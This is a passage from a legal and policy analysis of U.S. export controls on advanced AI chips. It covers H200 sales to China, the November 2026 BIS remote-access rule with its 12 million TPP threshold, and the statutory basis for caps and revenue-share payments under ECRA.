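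China's actions in 2026 mostly support Amodei. Beijing limited H200 imports to protect its own chip makers even though its companies were desperate for computing power, so American sales did not persuade it to give up on self-sufficiency. Huawei also had more demand than its factory capacity could meet. According to the transcript, DeepSeek asked for 200,000 Huawei chips and was allocated 16,000. Under those conditions, each H200 sold adds to China's total computing power and takes little business from Huawei.

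A defender of the sales could argue that Beijing restricted the H200 because it thought the chip threatened Huawei. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and domestic chips for running finished models, which suggests that China still depended on Nvidia for training, where it mattered most. DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's. But this dependence helps the United States only if it is willing to stop the supply later, and by then China will already have the chips. In the transcript, DeepSeek's founder expects the shortage of Huawei chips to last about three years, so sales during that period would help China when it most needs them.

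The ratio could reduce that harm only if it were small enough. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, called the policy "a Band-Aid" and saw the limit as a compromise that might be hard to enforce. Even with perfect enforcement, a cap of half of U.S. sales would allow many exports of a popular chip. Khan's 2 million H200s would have supported a whole industry, compared with a few good training clusters under a fixed limit of 100,000 for all of China.

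By December 2026, members of both parties opposed the sales. At Huang's Senate hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was also worried about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, a practice the January ratio did not limit.

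## A threshold on computing power served to Chinese companies: the November 2026 rule

BIS had begun to restrict the practice two weeks before that hearing, when its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a license to send AI chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the site gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s. The threshold also counts access by companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and the other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licenses for chip sales to five more countries, tightens the controls on foundries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

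The rule is an interim final rule, meaning it is binding even while BIS collects comments on it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. BIS released the rule on November 16, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual statement about authorship as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Because of an executive order, BIS uses "super intelligence," the administration's new term for AI, throughout the rule.

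### How Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. BIS had not expressly said that the requirement covered a data center in Malaysia that bought the chips itself and rented them to a company in Beijing. It had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

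Operators built data centers to rent computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting out computing power looked like a lawful way to serve the same customers.

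### When a supplier needs a license

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has an order for 64 B300 chips from a Japanese company's data center in Osaka. It has to work through these questions:

1. Does the control cover the product? It covers the chips in 3A090 (apart from paragraph c, which is for memory), the computers in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology.
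2. Is the data center outside the United States? If so, the control applies, even in an allied country like Japan.
3. Does the data center have customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country?
4. How much computing power does it give those customers, or will it give them, counting any linked data centers?
5. If the answer is more than 12 million TPP, does the server maker know this? Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability.

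If the server maker knows, it needs a license. No license exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS can also require a license by telling a company that a particular shipment presents an unacceptable risk.

The wording appears to cover every controlled chip going to such a data center, no matter who will use it. If the Osaka site already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the server maker would need a license even if the 64 new chips were for a Japanese hospital. An operator that crosses the threshold therefore risks losing its supply of chips for all its customers.

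Data centers in the United States are exempt because nobody has exported the chips inside them. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Osaka could rent the same number in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. American officials can investigate a site in Virginia much more easily than one in Osaka, so the exemption is less odd than it may seem in a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

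The review policy is also more lenient than the one for purchases. If a Chinese company wants to buy 1,000 H100s for its own site in Malaysia, BIS presumes denial. If it rents 1,000 from a Malaysian company that owns 10,000, BIS decides case by case. One possible reason is that an operator can cut off a tenant, whereas BIS has little control over chips that a Chinese company owns.

### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

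The National Law Review calculated that a few racks of Nvidia's newest chips, at 72 chips per rack, exceed the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s or H200s | about 127,000 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X chip | about 20,900 | 574 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2.59 million | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3.89 million | 4 |

The 334 B200s needed to exceed the threshold would draw about 0.6 megawatts in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, not counting cooling. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, so the new rule affects much smaller operations.

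The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that a buyer could have received each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. But that exception, which was never open to Chinese companies, limited purchases, while the new threshold limits only the computing power that Chinese companies rent.

BIS wrote that it wanted to restrict computing power at a level usable for "training or running of advanced SI models". The threshold is low for training. At peak speed, 758 H100s would need about five months for a training run of 10^25 operations, and over four years for one of 10^26. The chips would be more useful for running finished models, adapting existing ones and testing ideas before a larger run. A threshold meant only to prevent frontier training could have been many times higher, so BIS wanted either to restrict those other uses too or to leave a wide margin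 of safety.

The rule does not cap the total computing power that a Chinese company may rent, because the threshold applies to each operator separately. If a company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it has 7,000 chips, or about 111 million TPP, but each operator supplies only about 11 million, which is below the 12 million threshold. The company could not easily train one large model on ten separate clusters, but it could run a finished model for its customers on all of them.

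### Three linked sites and two Chinese customers

Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips among buildings. BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites networked to operate as a single pooled resource. The connection can be physical or digital. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that linked sites share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies run their sites this way, partly so that service continues if one site fails.

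Take a Japanese operator with linked sites in Osaka, Fukuoka and Sapporo. It rents H100s to two unrelated Chinese companies, A and B.

| Site | H100s for A | H100s for B | Both customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 300 | 200 | 500 (7.9 million TPP) |
| Fukuoka | 200 | 100 | 300 (4.7 million TPP) |
| Sapporo | 0 | 200 | 200 (3.2 million TPP) |
| All three | 500 (7.9 million TPP) | 500 (7.9 million TPP) | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) |

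No single site exceeds 12 million TPP, and neither customer's total across all three sites does. The operator exceeds the threshold only if BIS adds the two customers' totals together.

The wording leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS wrote in one sentence of the preamble of computing power provided to "an entity" with headquarters in a listed country, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Elsewhere it wrote of "companies", which suggests a single total. Lawyers' summaries differ in the same way. Katten describes a threshold for access by one company, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes access by "entities".

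Whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined matters most for large operators. If each customer is counted separately, one data center could serve twenty unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each, 14,000 in all, without a license. Separate counts would make sense if BIS worries about what a single developer could train. A combined total would better fit a concern about China's total computing power, and operators wouldn't have to prove that their Chinese customers are unrelated. A cautious operator would use the combined total until BIS settles the question.

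If BIS does add them together, the Japanese operator could apply for a license or withdraw about a quarter of the chips it rents to A and B. It could also stop pooling the three sites, since each is below the threshold by itself, but A could then no longer use its 500 chips as one resource.

It is also unclear how to count a customer whose use varies. WilmerHale pointed out that the rule does not define "remote access". A company that uses 2,000 H100s for one hour a day has access to about 32 million TPP during that hour, but its use averaged over the day is equivalent to about 83 chips. The phrase "access to" seems to fit the higher figure better, which would put many short jobs over the threshold.

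### The duty to ask about customers

A supplier can't avoid the license requirement by not asking who rents the chips. In a note to section 744.24, BIS wrote that it expects suppliers to obtain, and be able to provide, information about the data center's checks on its customers. Those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS wanted to prevent Chinese companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", a phrase The National Law Review quotes from the preamble.

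If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. For example, an Osaka operator might cite a confidentiality clause in its customers' contracts. BIS would still presume the supplier's knowledge, so the operator would have to renegotiate the contracts or find another way to satisfy its supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need.

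Holland & Knight thought the note's description of a Chinese company was broad, because it mentions control as well as ownership. If a Chinese investor owned 30 percent of a Singaporean AI company and appointed most of its board, the data center's checks would have to reveal this. But the chips the company rents might not count toward the 12 million TPP, because the license requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

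The requirement also covers computing power supplied "for" a Chinese company through another customer. According to Holland & Knight, this includes a customer from another country that trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. For example, a French developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway, train a model and license it to a phone maker in Shenzhen. The Norwegian data center's supplier may then need a license, even though the data center has no Chinese customer.

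Suppliers can learn who a data center's customers are more easily than who those customers work for. If the French developer signs the contract with Shenzhen a year after the chips arrive, the server maker cannot know about it at the time of the sale.

### Changes of use after delivery

For that reason, BIS also requires a license if a data center starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies after the chips are delivered. The data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get the license. Most export controls apply when goods move or change hands, but this one can apply to chips that stay in place if their use changes. Whether ECRA allows BIS to regulate a change in use is in dispute.

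A supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement and about BIS's guidance on checking customers. An operator in Osaka, for example, then can't later claim that it didn't know about the American rule.

BIS also closed a possible loophole for foreign-made products. The EAR often exempt a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. But a company that knows the product is going to a restricted data center cannot use that exemption for the AI chips inside it.

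### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't have one by then, even if they have applied, "face future export restrictions". BIS did not promise to decide within the 90 days, and industry has complained about slow licensing since 2025. An operator that applies in November could still have to choose in February between cutting off its Chinese customers and risking its future supply of chips.

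Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. For example, an operator might have signed a contract in October for service that starts in January, or a Chinese customer it was already serving in November might double its order in December. The preamble refers to data centers that were "providing" the computing power before publication, so the October contract probably does not qualify. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

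### The exclusion for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to computing power that a data center provides only for commercial recommender systems. BIS defines these as tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, based on things like a user's behavior and past purchases. A Chinese shopping site could rent 5,000 H100s in Singapore to choose which shoes to show its customers. Using the exclusion requires filing an online report with BIS.

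BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. They are also a large commercial use of AI chips, so the exclusion lets data centers in Southeast Asia keep some of their ordinary business with Chinese internet companies.

The exclusion does not, however, cover systems that incorporate generative models, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). If the shopping site adds a chatbot that writes its own recommendations, the exclusion no longer covers that system. Companies increasingly build such features, so the exclusion may cover less each year.

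The "exclusively" requirement is also hard to check. Chips that rank products during the day can train a language model at night, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell. The exclusion therefore depends mainly on the customer's honesty, although BIS will have a report that names the use and can compare it with later evidence.

### The older control and the 50 percent test

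In the preamble, BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 headquarters test. Many companies had understood the test's phrase "for an entity" to cover only chips that a Chinese company bought or received. BIS now says it also covers chips in someone else's data center if the Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50 percent of the site's total computing power.

A data center therefore faces one test based on an amount and another based on a share. The table shows both tests applied to operators that each have one Chinese customer.

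| H100s in the data center | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | No (9.5 million) | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | Yes (15.8 million) | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | Yes (19 million) | Yes |
| 2,000 | 500 | 25% | No (7.9 million) | No |

The share test matters most for small data centers built for a single Chinese tenant. It has no minimum size, so a site with 100 H100s could fail it. It would also stop a Chinese company from staying below 12 million TPP per site by renting most of ten small data centers. BIS has traditionally reviewed applications under the headquarters test with a presumption of denial, so an operator is probably better off failing only the 12 million TPP test.

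BIS wrote that the older control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips sent directly to Chinese companies, and advised anyone who had violated it to submit a voluntary disclosure. A Malaysian operator that rented 60 percent of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024 might therefore have received them illegally, although BIS had long said that cloud services were outside the EAR. The National Law Review mocked the claim that the control had always applied this way. BIS has now made its position on new rentals clear, so the dispute matters mainly for past ones.

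### Licenses for five more countries

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data center has Chinese customers. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Unlike section 744.24, this requirement guards against smuggling. A smuggler who moves chips from Johor to Shenzhen will not tell the supplier, so BIS wants to examine the sale before the chips leave.

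BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers the effect on national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the EAR.

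None of the five countries has a numerical cap. BIS can approve exports to a single Malaysian company that exceed Malaysia's entire allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule, or it can refuse an order for one server.

Small buyers are worse off than they would have been under the 2025 rule. BIS has abolished the license exception for small orders, so a Malaysian university now generally needs a license for its first eight-chip server. A Malaysian company that wants 100,000 H100s may do better or worse than under the old cap, depending on what BIS decides.

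Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this license if the supplier reports each month's transactions. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a server that ships on March 31, 2027, has to be in a report the next day. According to the National Law Review, it must identify:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
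- the destination and any additional end users
- the product, its classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date of the transaction

BIS could combine these reports with its license records to calculate how much computing power has gone to Malaysia since November 2026. The rule does not require BIS to limit that total, but officials would have most of the numbers they needed to set a cap later.

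The exemption favors American companies more than the AI Diffusion Rule did. An American cloud company can order chips for Malaysia without a license and no longer faces the 7 percent limit there, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for a license for every order. Section 744.24 still applies to the American company, so it needs a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Its advantage may not last, though. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that President Trump had recently spoken of restricting data centers that American companies operate abroad, but it was unclear what policy would follow.

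The United Arab Emirates keeps the arrangement it received in July, but being on the approved list does not exempt a company from section 744.24. If G42 rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it would exceed the threshold.

### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

A company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foundry outside China make them. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule gave foundries several ways to overcome its presumption that advanced chips fall under the strictest controls. The November rule removes two of these ways for designers from countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and from the five newly restricted countries. These designers now generally need approved or authorized status.

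BIS also added a license requirement for advanced AI chips whose designer has neither status, wherever the chips are going. This appears to answer Senator Warren's objection that the foundry rule depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry that makes such chips for an unvetted company in Singapore now needs a license under a rule that BIS does enforce.

The change also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight pointed out that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify for authorized status and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

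### What the rescission removed and what BIS kept

Rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule mostly made the text of the EAR match what BIS had been enforcing since May 2025. The table shows what happened to the rule's main parts.

| Part of the EAR | After November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips | Removed |
| Three groups of countries and the country allocations | Removed |
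| Data Center VEU status, with its caps for each company | Removed |
| License exceptions for favored countries and for small orders | Removed |
| Control on the weights of the most advanced AI models | Removed |
| General VEU program | Kept |
| Exception for Advanced Compute Manufacturing, for chips sent abroad for production work | Kept |
| Rule that brings foreign-made advanced chips under the EAR | Kept |
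| Headquarters test for Chinese companies abroad | Kept |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS then added the five new countries. An exporter who sells H100s to a German company for German customers no longer has to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement, because BIS has removed that requirement from the regulations.

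Removing the control on model weights leaves one gap in the 2025 design. A company may now be able to train an advanced model in Osaka for itself and later send the weights to China without an AI-specific license. Section 744.24 covers part of this gap by restricting the computing power used to train models for Chinese companies, but it applies to hardware and its use, not to the trained weights.

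### First reactions

Law firms mostly stressed the work the rule would create. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called it the largest expansion of advanced-computing controls so far under the Trump administration, and Holland & Knight expected a significant new burden for companies throughout the supply chain. Katten saw some good news for data centers in allied countries, since they can still buy American chips, but it advised anyone who owns, finances or supplies such a data center to check existing customers for Chinese ownership right away.

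The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers in the country would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Although the minister was not responding to the rule, the policy could now help Malaysian buyers because BIS considers a country's own controls when it reviews their applications. The disclosures would also help Malaysian officials notice a warehouse that imports thousands of chips but uses very little electricity.

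### How far the rule is "AI Diffusion 2.0"

In March 2026 an industry source called BIS's draft replacement rule "diffusion 2.0". The November rule resembles the original diffusion rule less than that draft did.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a cap | About 150 | None |
| Limit on an American cloud company's share of computing power abroad | 50% outside the United States, 7% in any middle-group country | None |
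| Polish company buying 5,000 H100s for Polish customers | License, counted toward Poland's cap | No license |
| Malaysian university buying eight H100s | No license | License |
| Renting computing power to Chinese companies | Mainly indirect limits | License above 12 million TPP |

The label is wrong about caps, the most distinctive part of the 2025 rule, because the November rule sets no total for any country. Its only new threshold applies to the computing power a data center rents to Chinese companies. Governments that objected to second-tier status have also mostly got what they wanted. Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland need no license for ordinary chip purchases, although Israel's chip designers have a new problem.

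The label is more accurate for Southeast Asia. As under the original rule, Malaysia and Singapore are in a less favored group than Germany, American companies have an easier route to building in Southeast Asia, and the U.S. government relies on data centers to check their own customers. A Malaysian buyer might prefer the original rule because it at least specified how many chips the country could expect.

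The November rule is stricter than its predecessor on rented computing power. BIS now requires a license for the rental itself when the computing power served to Chinese companies exceeds a fairly low threshold, whether the data center is in Osaka, Frankfurt or Johor.

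## The legal authority for caps

BIS needs authority from Congress for every limit on quantity, including a license requirement for a rental in Osaka. For dual-use goods, that authority comes mainly from ECRA, enacted in August 2018 as part of the annual defense act. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists other statutes that restrict exports, including the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the president can use after declaring an emergency.

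### What Congress authorized in 2018

The text of ECRA is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021). Congress did not list a quota, an allocation or a cap among the powers it granted, so a lawyer defending one has to rely on more general provisions. These matter most:

| Section of Title 50 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4811 | The policy that controls must serve |
| 4812 | The president's power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and over a short list of activities by Americans |
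| 4813 | Sixteen powers for the Secretary of Commerce, including licenses with conditions, lists of dangerous foreign companies, and exceptions |
| 4815 | The licensing procedure and a ban on fees |
| 4821 | An exemption from most of the usual rules on how agencies make regulations and how courts review them |

Both sides of a dispute could quote section 4811. Congress wanted to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm U.S. security, and it allowed controls that significantly further U.S. foreign policy. But it wanted controls used "only to the extent necessary" and only after full consideration of their economic effects. It also said that unilateral U.S. controls are generally less effective when the same goods are widely available from foreign suppliers.

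The section ends by allowing the government to use these powers only to further "all of the objectives" it lists. Taken literally, that would rule out most export controls, since few both preserve military superiority and help American companies compete. A court would more likely let the government balance the objectives.

The last power in section 4813 is to take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law, unless another law prohibits it. BIS cited this clause, among others, when it issued the H200 rule. The clause easily supports a new means of control, such as a certificate or a public dashboard, but it is weaker support for regulating a new subject, because the action still has to carry out a power that Congress granted elsewhere.

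### How the rules cover chips made in Taiwan

Suppose TSMC ships H100s from Taiwan to a server maker in Malaysia, and the chips never enter the United States. Congress dealt with such cases by defining a reexport to include a shipment from one foreign country to another, and by giving the president power over foreign companies as well as American ones. But the item must be "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which Congress did not define.

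BIS fills the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which puts certain foreign-made goods under the EAR because American technology helped to make them. The version for AI chips asks three questions:

1. Is the product a controlled chip, or a computer or other item that contains one?
2. Is it the direct product of certain American software or technology, or did it come from a plant whose major equipment is?
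3. Is it going to a destination that the rule covers?

If all the answers are yes, the product is under the EAR, although it may not need a license. For an advanced chip, the answer to the second question is rarely no, because the leading factories all depend on American tools. The answer to the third used to depend heavily on the destination. In 2022 the rule mostly concerned shipments to China, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world. In November 2026 BIS kept this worldwide scope while removing most of the other 2025 provisions. Morrison Foerster called the decision to keep it a major development. Without that scope, BIS would have had trouble applying its new data center control to chips going from Taiwan to Japan.

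ECRA does not mention the foreign direct product rule. But the Commerce Department had used versions of the rule for decades before ECRA passed in 2018, and Congress gave the department power over foreign companies without telling it to stop using them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since extended the rule, for instance in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which dealt with chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The AI Diffusion Rule added a version for the weights of AI models, which BIS has now removed, according to Holland & Knight.

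A company like TSMC has little reason to test the theory in court, because it needs American equipment and customers more than it needs any one shipment.

### A total for each country

The AI Diffusion Rule set a policy of denial for license applications to export a 50,001st H100 to Portugal, but it did not directly prohibit the export. The legal argument for caps therefore depends on BIS's discretion over licenses. Section 4813 allows the Secretary to require licenses and attach conditions to them. If BIS may refuse an order because Portugal already has enough chips, it can presumably announce in advance how many it considers enough.

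A challenger would begin with the license requirement, because it is hard to argue that a large data center in Lisbon would add to Portugal's military potential in a way that harms the United States. BIS could answer that chips in Portugal might end up in China, and that ECRA allows controls for foreign policy reasons too. Section 4812 also directs the president to seek other governments' cooperation, which is consistent with doubling the cap for governments that gave the United States assurances.

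Congress also told the Secretary to set up a process for judging whether comparable foreign products are available in large enough quantities to make a control ineffective. Opponents of the caps said Huawei would supply the chips that U.S. companies could not. But if Kessler's estimate of Huawei's production is right, BIS could have shown that foreign supply in 2025 was far too small to make the caps ineffective.

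The policy statement treats quantity as a security matter in one place, where Congress mentions "destabilizing numbers or types of conventional weapons". AI chips are not weapons, so this phrase only loosely supports capping the number exported.

### The older quotas for scarce goods

American export law has long included explicit quotas, but their purpose was to keep scarce goods at home. In 1973 the Nixon administration allowed exporters to ship only half of the soybeans they had already contracted to sell. The Export Administration Act of 1979 limited exports of unprocessed western red cedar logs from state and federal land to 30 million board feet in the first year, 15 million in the second and 5 million in the third.

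*Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 1991) names three grounds for restricting exports under the 1979 act: national security, foreign policy and short supply. Section 7 of the act covered short supply. A food-aid statute, in a compilation by the U.S. House of Representatives, refers to any "quantitative limitation on exports" that the president might impose under that section. Congress also required the Commerce Department to award some licenses under a quota on grounds other than an exporter's past sales, so established companies could not take the whole quota. The AI Diffusion Rule had no comparable method for dividing a country's allocation.

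A note in the U.S. Code (2020) shows that ECRA repealed most of the 1979 act, including section 7, and the new policy statement does not list short supply as a purpose. An opponent of caps could argue that Congress knew how to authorize quotas and chose not to in 2018. BIS could reply that Congress removed a reason for restricting exports but left the department free to choose how to restrict them for security.

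BIS has the better argument on country allocations. The allocations were mainly meant to control where large clusters were built and to reduce smuggling, and Congress did not rule out quantity limits for those purposes. The repeal is a bigger problem for the H200 rule, because part of that rule is meant to protect American buyers from a shortage.

### Limits on named companies

ECRA firmly supports decisions about particular companies. The Secretary can list foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy and restrict exports to them. BIS can also notify an individual exporter that it needs a license. The government used such a notice to stop H20 sales in April 2025 without first changing the published thresholds.

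The list of approved companies in the United Arab Emirates exempts them from a license requirement. In ECRA, Congress allowed exceptions "as warranted" to further the law's objectives, which leaves BIS a lot of room to favor G42 over a competitor. The condition that G42 become a U.S. company is unusual, but ECRA does not prohibit it, and BIS could give a security reason for it.

The caps on validated end users would have rested on the power to impose conditions on licenses and "other authorizations". Congress allowed such conditions on American companies as well as foreign ones. It also applied the controls to every kind of transaction, expressly including arrangements within a company, so Oracle could not have escaped its 7 percent limit in Malaysia by arguing that it was only sending servers to its own subsidiary. The requirement to keep half of a company's computing power in the United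 States is less obviously an export control, but it applied only to companies that chose to seek validated end-user status.

The reported limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese customer also falls within licensing discretion, but its secrecy is harder to defend. Congress required the system to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and told the Secretary to keep the public appropriately informed of policy changes. A buyer might reasonably argue that a numerical limit applied to every large customer is a policy, so the public should have been told about it. These duties are vague, however, and the law gives buyers almost no way to enforce them.

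### A ratio tied to American sales

The H200 ratio is legally a condition for case-by-case review of a license application, although the law firm Pillsbury calls it a "volume cap". The power to attach conditions to licenses fairly clearly covers it.

The question is whether the condition serves a purpose in ECRA. The Bureau of Industry and Security tied the condition to national security, writing in the rule that China should not exceed the United States in computing capability or supply, and that exports should not take foundry capacity from American users. The first reason matches Congress's aim of preserving military superiority. The second looks much like the short-supply controls that Congress repealed, since it would apply even if the chips were harmless in China.

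BIS could cite section 4815, which requires it to refuse a license that would significantly harm the defense industrial base. One kind of harm is making an item "produced in the United States" less available to the Defense Department or another federal agency. But TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and most American buyers of the chip are private companies, so the provision covers only a small part of what the ratio protects.

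This weakness may never matter in court. If Nvidia sued and won, a judge might strike down the whole January policy, and Nvidia's Chinese sales would return to a presumption of denial. An American cloud company that wanted a stricter ratio would struggle to show that a particular shipment to China had delayed its order.

### A share of the revenue

Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. This agreement conflicts with the text of ECRA more directly than any other arrangement so far, because Congress banned in that law any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application.

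The argument that the companies would pay for completed sales, and not for BIS to read their applications, is weak if BIS would have refused the licenses without the promise of payment. BIS's power to set license conditions is also weak support for the payment, because courts usually apply a specific ban over a general power. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, so there was no official text to check for another legal basis.

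The Constitution's Export Clause is a separate obstacle. It says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court enforces it strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Court struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the tax was not on the goods themselves. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), it rejected a harbor charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value instead of the exporter's use of the harbor. A payment of 15 percent of revenue is also based on value and is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a license.

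The clause may not apply to every sale, however. It protects goods exported from a U.S. state, and an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China never passes through one. The fee ban applies to these sales too, because it also covers reexport licenses.

The government collects its 25 percent on H200s through an import tariff, which is legally much safer than charging for a license. The tariff is imposed under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. The Constitution allows import tariffs, and ECRA's fee ban does not cover a duty charged under another law.

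An opponent could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax. The January policy favors only H200s that ship from the United States, and the tariff exempts chips that support the American technology supply chain, so much of the burden falls on chips imported only to be re-exported. A court would have to decide whether to judge the tariff by that effect or by the fact that importation formally triggers it.

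The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) makes it harder to find another basis for such payments. The Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include a power to impose tariffs. ECRA also refers to regulating exports, and a court would probably be no more willing to read it as allowing the government to charge for them. The section 232 tariff does not depend on either law.

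Finding someone to challenge the payments in court is difficult. Nvidia and AMD would have the clearest right to sue, but they wanted the licenses and accepted the terms. Ordinary taxpayers generally can't sue over an agreement between the government and a company. A legally doubtful payment can therefore go unchallenged for years.

### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing power

In a 2009 opinion on rented computing, quoted by WilmerHale, BIS said that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The opinion followed the usual meaning of an export. If a customer in Beijing rents an H100 in Osaka, the chip stays in Osaka and the customer receives the results over the network.

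BIS had treated software the same way. According to a Legal 500 article, a company could host commercial or dual-use software on an American server and let foreigners use it there as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The article describes the November 2026 rule as a substantial narrowing of the old position, though not a complete reversal.

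ECRA, which Congress passed in 2018, defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology". Renting out computing power is a service, so it falls outside that definition. Congress also gave the president power over some activities of Americans, including services, but only in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, foreign military intelligence and a few similar subjects. That list does not include renting out computing power for ordinary AI work. The power also would not reach the many operators in Southeast Asia that are not American.

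The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the hardware. How well that works depends on when the chips arrived.

When a server maker sends a new shipment of chips to a restricted data center, a physical item is moving, and Congress expressly allowed restrictions based on end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" because Chinese companies already needed licenses to receive the same chips. Export controls often depend on what a buyer will do with the goods, which weakens a possible argument that BIS is using the shipment to regulate a later service.

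For chips already in place abroad, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. ECRA supports this reading because it defines the term to include a change in an item's "end-use or end user" within a single foreign country. But an operator in Osaka that starts renting chips to a customer in Beijing could argue that the use has not changed, because it was already renting them out. BIS could reply that the end user has changed, but the new user is in Beijing, so the change may not be within the same foreign country, and nobody has sent the chip to Beijing.

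BIS would have a stronger case if it described the use more precisely, for example as training models for Chinese companies rather than renting out chips. It would still have to explain why the same rental was not a transfer under the 2009 and 2014 guidance.

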